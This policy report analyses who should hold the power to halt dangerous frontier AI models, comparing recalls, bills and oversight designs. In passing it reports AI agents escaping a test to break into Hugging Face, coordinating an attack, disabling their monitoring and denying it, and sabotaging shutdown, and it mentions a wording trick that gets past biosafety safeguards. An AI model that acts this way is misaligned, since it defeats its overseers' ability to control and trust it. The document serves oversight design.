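The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called the grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. The aircraft still could not return to service at once, because the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective action on each existing US aircraft before its next flight, along with new pilot training and maintenance. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that the agency also had to approve each US airline's revised training programme.

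Under the FAA's (2020) Federal Register notice, the ban on existing US-registered aircraft ended only when the repair requirement came into force, so there was no gap in which an unrepaired aircraft could legally fly.

Under the grounding order, the airlines had to meet conditions that addressed the known danger before the aircraft could return to service. Perez points out that the order set no return date and did not require the accident investigation to be finished first. An AI authority could similarly state which tests a model must pass, who will run them and whether access will return in stages.

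An aircraft type stays in production for decades, so Boeing had good reason to spend 20 months repairing one. A frontier model may be out of date in that time, and its developer might abandon it and release a successor with the same fault. An order should therefore also cover later models that share the fault's cause.

### Tesla's recall by software update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, secured a fix to about two million Teslas without taking them off the road. It had investigated Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs constant supervision by the driver. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes and found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to play a part.

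NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla in late 2023. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but accepted a voluntary recall that December, Digital Dealer reports. The recall was a free over-the-air software update that added controls and warnings.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the update on about 90% of the 2,031,220 cars by its first report in May 2024, and on 99% by January 2026. The recall was very successful by the usual measure, the share of products repaired.

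But NHTSA had already begun to doubt that the update worked. On 25 April 2024 it closed the original investigation and opened another into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes and concerns from tests of updated cars as grounds for the new inquiry. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one set of tests, with the camera in the car covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had installed the fix in nearly every car, but this did not show that it had removed the danger.

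Leaving a product in use during an investigation is sometimes the right choice. In 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It closed the inquiry in July 2026 after finding little evidence of a hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Keeping those cars off the road for four years would have greatly burdened their owners for little benefit.

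### Copies that nobody can recall

Tesla had a direct connection to its cars, yet about 24,000 still lacked the update two years later. The developer of an open-weight model has no such connection to the people who have downloaded it. Someone who runs the model on their own machines may control the model, the program and the servers, so an order to the developer would not affect their use of it.

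Removing the weights from download sites can still slow their spread. Perez compares this kind of measure to the EU court ruling that made Google remove certain links from search results for a person's name. The page stayed online, but fewer people found it. None of the laws he surveyed is directed at the sites that distribute models. An authority could also order cloud companies to stop running the model for customers, which would affect people without powerful computers of their own.

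If 10,000 people hold copies of a model and 99% obey an order to delete them, 100 people will still have copies. Those 100 are likely to include the people who most want to misuse the model. They can train it further, which may make it hard for an inspector to recognise it as the same model.

### Orders that cross borders

A national order can have too much effect abroad or too little. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off customers in every country, though other governments had no part in the decision. Withdrawing a model from the EU market, by contrast, could leave it in service elsewhere, and some Europeans would probably find ways to use it.

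Courts disagree about whether such orders should apply worldwide. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain search results worldwide, while in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A worldwide order lets one country decide for all the others, but a local one may be easy to evade.

In aviation, each country decides for itself whether to ground an aircraft, and the system relies on regulators to share information. China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. When the FAA lifted its ban, it sent aviation authorities abroad a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) about the steps for returning the aircraft to service. This approach works for aircraft because each country can keep them out of its airspace, but it works less well for an AI agent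 whose program, model and targets are in three different countries.

Voluntary cooperation can fill part of the gap. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But one participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### Checking that an order worked

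After an intervention, an inspector needs to find out whether the developer complied and whether the danger is gone. Even compliance can be hard to verify. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This requirement gives an honest company a reason to search carefully for copies, but it does not let an outsider check whether any remain.

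A developer can also follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. When a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. The court held Apple in contempt. An AI developer might similarly close the public service named in an order and offer the same model under another name.

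Checking that the cause of the problem is gone takes more technical skill. Because a developer can train a model to pass a known test, inspectors should also try variations of that test. They should check whether the fix has created new faults, and inspect the model again after release, since some problems appear only in use. NHTSA, for example, needed crash reports from updated cars as well as its own tests.

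Even where separate bodies inspect models and order interventions, they must work together after an order is issued. The body that issued the order needs the inspector's findings before it can lift or tighten the order. The inspector needs continued access to a model that may no longer be in service, and the order may be the only legal basis for that access. A developer has a strong reason to cooperate if it wants to return the model to service, as FirstEnergy had when it needed approval to restart its Davis-Besse nuclear plant. It has much less reason to help find hidden copies of a model it has lost permanently, so compulsory inspection is more necessary after a permanent withdrawal or deletion than after a suspension.

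### Evidence to preserve

A careless shutdown can destroy evidence an inspector needs. OpenAI's first account of the July incident described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack. A remedy designed for one system would not have addressed how the agents organised themselves.

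An order should require the developer and anyone else who runs the system to keep:

- the exact weights, together with the filters and standing instructions in use at the time
- logs of requests, answers and actions, including any chain of thought
- messages between agents
- a list of the agent's accounts, passwords and unfinished tasks
- a record of who halted each part of the system, and when

The weights alone may not be enough to reproduce what happened, because the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools. Someone may also need the list of unfinished tasks right away in order to cancel them.

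Few rules cover any of this beyond the record-keeping duty in China's 2026 measures on human-like AI. Of the American proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve weights and telemetry (automatic records of how a system ran).

The records should be stored where the agent cannot change them, because models in experiments have disabled their monitoring and then denied it. Staff should copy the records before shutting the agent down, unless the delay would let serious harm continue. Logs may contain customers' private conversations, and the weights may be dangerous if stolen, so the order should specify who can see each and when the developer may delete them.

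## Who should hold the power to intervene in frontier AI

Perez notes that by early October 2026 Congress had still not decided who should be able to stop a dangerous AI model. After the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government could now stop a frontier model, but nobody had settled who should decide or what evidence should justify the decision. Axios also expected that neither companies nor governments would accept the other having sole authority.

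The power to intervene has at least seven possible holders. The ratings below are rough judgments based largely on how similar bodies have behaved in banking, nuclear power and emergencies.

| Holder | Knowledge of the model | Independence from the developer | Speed | Accountable to | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | High | Depends on who pays it and grants access | Hours | Courts, if the law allows review | Fear of losing access or of missing a danger |
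| A minister or security department | Low without an evaluator | Fairly high, though governments also buy AI | Hours | The head of government, legislature and courts | Politics and lobbying |
| An independent commission | High if well staffed | High | Hours to weeks | Courts and the legislature | Lobbying and political appointments |
| A court | Low, since it relies on the parties' experts | Very high | Days to months | Higher courts | Little |
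| Two bodies that must agree | High if one is an evaluator | High | That of the slower body | Unclear, since each can blame the other | Pressure on either body can prevent an order |
| A supervisor inside the company | Very high | Depends on the contract | Minutes to hours | Whoever appoints the supervisor | Friendships and reliance on the company |
| The developer alone | Highest | None | Minutes | Customers, investors and courts | Competition |

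The people who know a model best tend to depend most on its developer. Judges are the most independent but usually know the least about the model, so most of the proposals involve more than one body.

### An evaluator that can only recommend

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make testing compulsory but leave the decision on release to the developer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Under the blueprint, developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safety measures, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but could release the model regardless of the findings. If CAISI missed a deadline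 set by law, the developer could go ahead without the results.

Khan's sharpest criticism is that that deadline would weaken the testing requirement when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could test four models in a month and developers submitted six, two might be released untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A larger budget would also help. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, several times the $15 million that Sexton reported, but Khan expects the pay of scarce experts to be a tighter constraint than computing power.

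The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations, as CAISI would, but it can send them to a regulator with the power to issue orders. CAISI would send its recommendations to the company that wants to sell the model.

OpenAI's blueprint relies for enforcement on publicity, penalties for breaking the disclosure and safety rules, and liability for severe harms. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo them. The threat of a lawsuit may still make a company more careful. But no company can pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat is weakest against the largest harms.

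Congress could instead let the evaluator block models, as the EU has done with the European Commission, and accept that developers may be less candid with the evaluator.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give a cabinet secretary the power to intervene in frontier AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from one sponsor's office, describes the first as a measure against AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

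The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

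- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- people lose control of a system, for example because it pursues a goal that nobody intended

An inspector's finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify, however reliable the finding. The exclusion for testing may leave another gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the intrusion. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they escaped. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

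An order under the Kill Switch Act would take effect immediately and have no expiry date. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The developer could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

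The bill deals better with what happens after an order. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means.

### From private verifiers to the FRONTIER Act

The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out of a broader plan by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte's office invited comments on a first version of the plan on 4 June, in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that this draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire private verifiers licensed by CAISI. The verifiers would audit whether developers met the transparency requirements. The House Democratic Commission on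 AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the private verifiers and sets out how their findings could lead to an order. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to give a licensed verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

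*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Help with a weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 might not have counted if Anthropic was right that other public models gave the same help.

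The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

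Several details address problems with earlier orders. An order could apply to particular users or uses instead of the whole model. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it, because Anthropic had no such conditions in June. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The Interior Department in effect did that with its drilling ban in 2010.

One politician, the Secretary, would still make the decision. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who licenses the verifiers, but would not need that official's agreement. The Secretary could also ignore a verifier's warning. Another weakness is that the emergency power covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only the largest developers must have a verifier, so the Secretary might have to act at a smaller company that has no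 standing verifier.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports using verifiers because they can adapt as knowledge improves, whereas technical standards written into law are hard to change. But the bill would let developers choose their own verifiers, and it would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A verifier that wanted to keep a client could therefore be lenient with little legal risk. The bill does require certificates of independence and an annual government report on the verification market, which would make leniency easier to notice.

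LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in early September. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had been pressing for a committee vote that month and for new rules on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

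### Seventy-two hours, then a judge

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would give officials a much shorter period to act alone. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have government examiners test models and inspect developers' safety practices continuously. The examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's safety plan addressed. Only senior officials in offices named by law, advised by technical staff, could then issue an emergency order.

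The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Under both House bills, a developer has to challenge an order it thinks is wrong, whereas ARI's plan requires the government to go to court to keep its order in force. A weak order is harder to sustain under ARI's plan because officials must put their evidence before a judge within three days. The plan also suits the abilities of judges, who are too slow and know too little about AI to make the first decision but can test whether an official had good reasons for it.

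The plan leaves legislators to name the offices and set the fixed period. If that period were six months, the 72-hour limit would mean much less. ARI also wants each developer's safety plan to state when the developer must stop. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further work or deployment until the dispute was settled. Depending on who could raise a dispute, that clause might stop more models than the emergency power would.

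One of several options in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is a stricter version in which a government agency could obtain a remedy only by suing the developer. For imminent catastrophes, the law might allow a temporary restriction that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

### Commissions and second keys

An independent commission could employ its own engineers and have some independence from the president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the obvious model, though the Davis-Besse case shows that such a body can still hesitate to act. The new commission's political independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss commissioners at will. Five commissioners would also need time to meet and vote, so the law should let the chair act alone for the first few days.

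One option in Anthropic's framework comes close to a two-key rule. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, but only on one of four specified violations:

- the developer has not published the required reports or evaluations
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

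The agency could restrict a model only if someone outside the agency found it dangerous or the company broke a rule about testing. An official who disliked a company could not restrict its model just by calling it dangerous. But a lenient evaluator could leave the agency without grounds to act. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies could not pick the most lenient. As a developer subject to these rules, Anthropic has an interest in limiting the agency's discretion, although the limits would also protect its competitors.

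A second key causes the least delay when it comes after the first, as in ARI's plan, where a court holds it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also use two keys in the opposite direction, requiring two people to agree before a system can run faster than people can respond. They consider that decision irreversible. A disagreement would then favour caution, as it does under the 90-day rule for failing US banks.

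### A supervisor with a contract

No law is needed to give someone outside a company the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an embedded supervisor whose contract with the developer includes a right to halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment

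The supervisor would raise a concern first with a named senior person at the company, then with the board, and finally with an independent body, with a time limit at each step. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company directly paid the people supervising it. The person holding the stop power would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a fast appeal, a public record of every override, and an emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

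This arrangement would put the decision close to the evidence, but the independent body does not exist yet, and the company would have to consent and keep consenting. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing the loss of years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work somewhere the contract did not reach. They think investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but that binding unwilling developers would take a law. They would bring the power to stop work into force only when enough companies had signed, because a company that was alone in accepting it might fall behind its rivals.

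None of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by November 2026 gives an evaluator the power to intervene, and the developer alone still decides. The developer has the best information and can act within minutes. It sometimes does, as when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August. But a company can pause only its own models, and it bears the burden of the pause while competitors carry on.

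A developer might refuse an order to halt its system or be unable to carry it out, no matter who gives the order. Perez therefore proposes an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, for example by requiring the company whose servers run the system to stop it. He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends.

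### A finding on a Friday evening

Suppose an inspector finds at 6 p.m. on a Friday that a simple change in wording gets past a popular model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the trick. The developer could shut down the service within an hour, but would need until 6 p.m. on Tuesday to build and test a new filter.

The table shows how this invented case would unfold under four designs. It assumes that the developer acts only when forced to, and that the officials and the supervisor respond quickly. The supervisor's contract is also partly invented: it covers models already in use, which the published list of three actions does not, and it sets the emergency stop at 48 hours.

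| Time | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | ARI's plan | Supervisor's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | An inspector finds the flaw | A private verifier finds it | A government examiner finds it | The embedded supervisor finds it |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Homeland Security hears of it but cannot issue an order, because no covered incident has occurred | The verifier refers it to the Commerce Secretary | The examiner reports it to an official with emergency authority | The supervisor tells a senior executive and uses the emergency stop. Users lose access |
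| Friday, midnight | The model stays in use | The Secretary orders a suspension without notice. Users lose access | The official orders a suspension. Users lose access | The model stays off |
| Sunday, 8 p.m. | The model stays in use | The suspension continues | The suspension continues | The independent body extends the stop, or it lapses |
| Monday, midnight | The model stays in use | The suspension can run for up to 45 days | The government has asked a court for more time, or the order lapses | The model stays off if the independent body agreed |
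| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The developer installs the filter | The developer applies to have the order lifted. The Secretary has 14 days to answer | Examiners test the filter, and the government can drop its request | The supervisor tests the filter and restores access |
| Who hears an appeal | Nobody, since there is no order | The Commerce Department, then a federal court | The court that considers the extension | Whoever the contract names |

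Attackers would have two hours to use the flaw under the supervisor's contract, six hours under the FRONTIER Act or ARI's plan, and four days under the Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security could act within those four days only if a covered incident occurred, by which time ten people might have died.

How quickly the FRONTIER Act would take the model out of use depends heavily on the verifier, which must refer the matter as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most. If it waited the full 72 hours, until 6 p.m. on Monday, and the Secretary took another four, the model would stay in use for 76 hours, nearly as long as under the Kill Switch Act. A shorter limit would help, as would requiring the verifier to telephone the Commerce Department before writing anything down.

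A complete suspension may not be necessary. The developer might be able to block all biology questions by 9 p.m. and leave the rest of the service running. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows such a partial order, and the other designs don't rule one out. Most users would lose nothing, but some students and scientists would be unable to get answers to biology questions that weekend.

The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint would have little power over a model already in use. Its compulsory test comes before release, and after that it could only recommend that the developer fix or withdraw the model.

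### The same evening with a mistaken finding

Now suppose the inspector was wrong, having accidentally tested the "helpful-only" version that developers supply to evaluators. The public model would have refused every request. The developer discovers the mistake in its logs at noon on Saturday.

| Design | When users get the model back | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | They never lose it | None |
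| Supervisor's contract | Saturday, 2 p.m., once the supervisor has repeated the test | 18 hours |
| ARI's plan | Monday, midnight, if the official will not admit the mistake but does not go to court | 3 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Saturday noon two weeks later, if the Secretary takes the full 14 days to answer | 14½ days |

The figures for ARI's plan and the FRONTIER Act assume that officials are reluctant to restore access. Sensible officials could restore it on Saturday afternoon, and the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to lift the order once it was clear the model posed no imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who had just shut down a popular service might want several more tests before admitting a mistake. ARI's deadline makes such a delay difficult, because the government would soon have to defend the finding in court. The FRONTIER Act could achieve something similar by requiring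 an answer within a day when a developer claims the inspector tested the wrong model.

An on-site supervisor can correct a mistaken order fastest, by running the test again. An inspector's access to the model therefore matters as much for ending a mistaken order as for making a good one.

The Kill Switch Act does well here only because a finding cannot trigger it. A false report of a covered incident could trigger an order with no end date, and the developer might wait five days for the Secretary to reconsider and longer for a court.

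The appeals in these designs are mainly for developers. A hospital that relied on the model would have to wait for others to settle the dispute, although the Kill Switch Act would require the developer to warn users where practicable.

### The case against a government power to block models

Some critics oppose giving any government this power, in part because they think it would slow useful work even if no government used it. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a commentary on the June order, argues that every model will have weaknesses that need patching, as all software does. If any weakness could bring an unexplained ban, companies would hold back useful new models, including ones that help defenders repair software before criminals attack it. A ban may also send users to foreign open-weight models, which the authority could not recall.

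Supporters reply that the law can set a high threshold. They argue that a risk of 50 deaths is far more serious than an ordinary software flaw, and that a three-day suspension is far less burdensome than needing a licence before every release. This is a fairly strong defence of a short emergency power, but a weaker defence of orders that officials can renew indefinitely, as under the FRONTIER Act, because investors and customers cannot tell when such an order will end. Nobody has measured how much delay either power would cause.

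Retaliation is a more immediate worry. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described an administration using increasingly drastic powers against the AI industry, "and Anthropic in particular", with little sign of a coherent strategy. An official with a grudge against a company could cite secret evidence of danger, and the company might lose its customers before a judge saw that evidence. A rival with friends in government might escape an order it deserved.

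The proposed safeguards would make it harder for officials to misuse the power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and put the burden of proof on the Secretary. Anthropic's framework would have the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard, and could require a finding from outside the agency. None of these rules would stop a determined official from disrupting a company's business for a few days. An early court deadline would limit the damage, but even 72 hours could be expensive for a company about to sign its largest contract.

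Opponents also expect large companies to capture the regulator. When Dario Amodei called for a blocking power in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that the order against Anthropic might help its strategy by setting a precedent for a licensing system. That seems doubtful given how much the order hurt the company, though Anthropic could still benefit from the rules that follow.

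Khan states the concern more concretely. Compulsory tests and audits could burden any start-up that reaches the frontier, and developers who help design the tests also influence what counts as dangerous. The proposals address the first problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties. Anthropic's would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The second problem is harder to address because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan recommends publishing the test methods, having independent experts validate them and letting the public body decide the final version.

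Officials might also come to use an emergency power for lesser dangers, a risk that Ackerman accepted in his own plan. ARI would let its whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, so an earlier review of each order would probably do more to prevent this.

Opponents would rather rely on competition, published test results and lawsuits. Those may well be enough when the harm is limited and a court can compensate the victims. They are poor protection against a model that could help kill thousands of people, because the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a reckless company and damages cannot compensate the dead.

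Even if these bills were rejected, the US government could still restrict AI models through export controls, as it did in June without a published finding or a fixed end date. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give opponents of arbitrary orders a protection they lack today. But the Commerce Secretary's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that the Act's restriction doesn't cover orders issued for such a reason. To close that gap, Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against hosted models.
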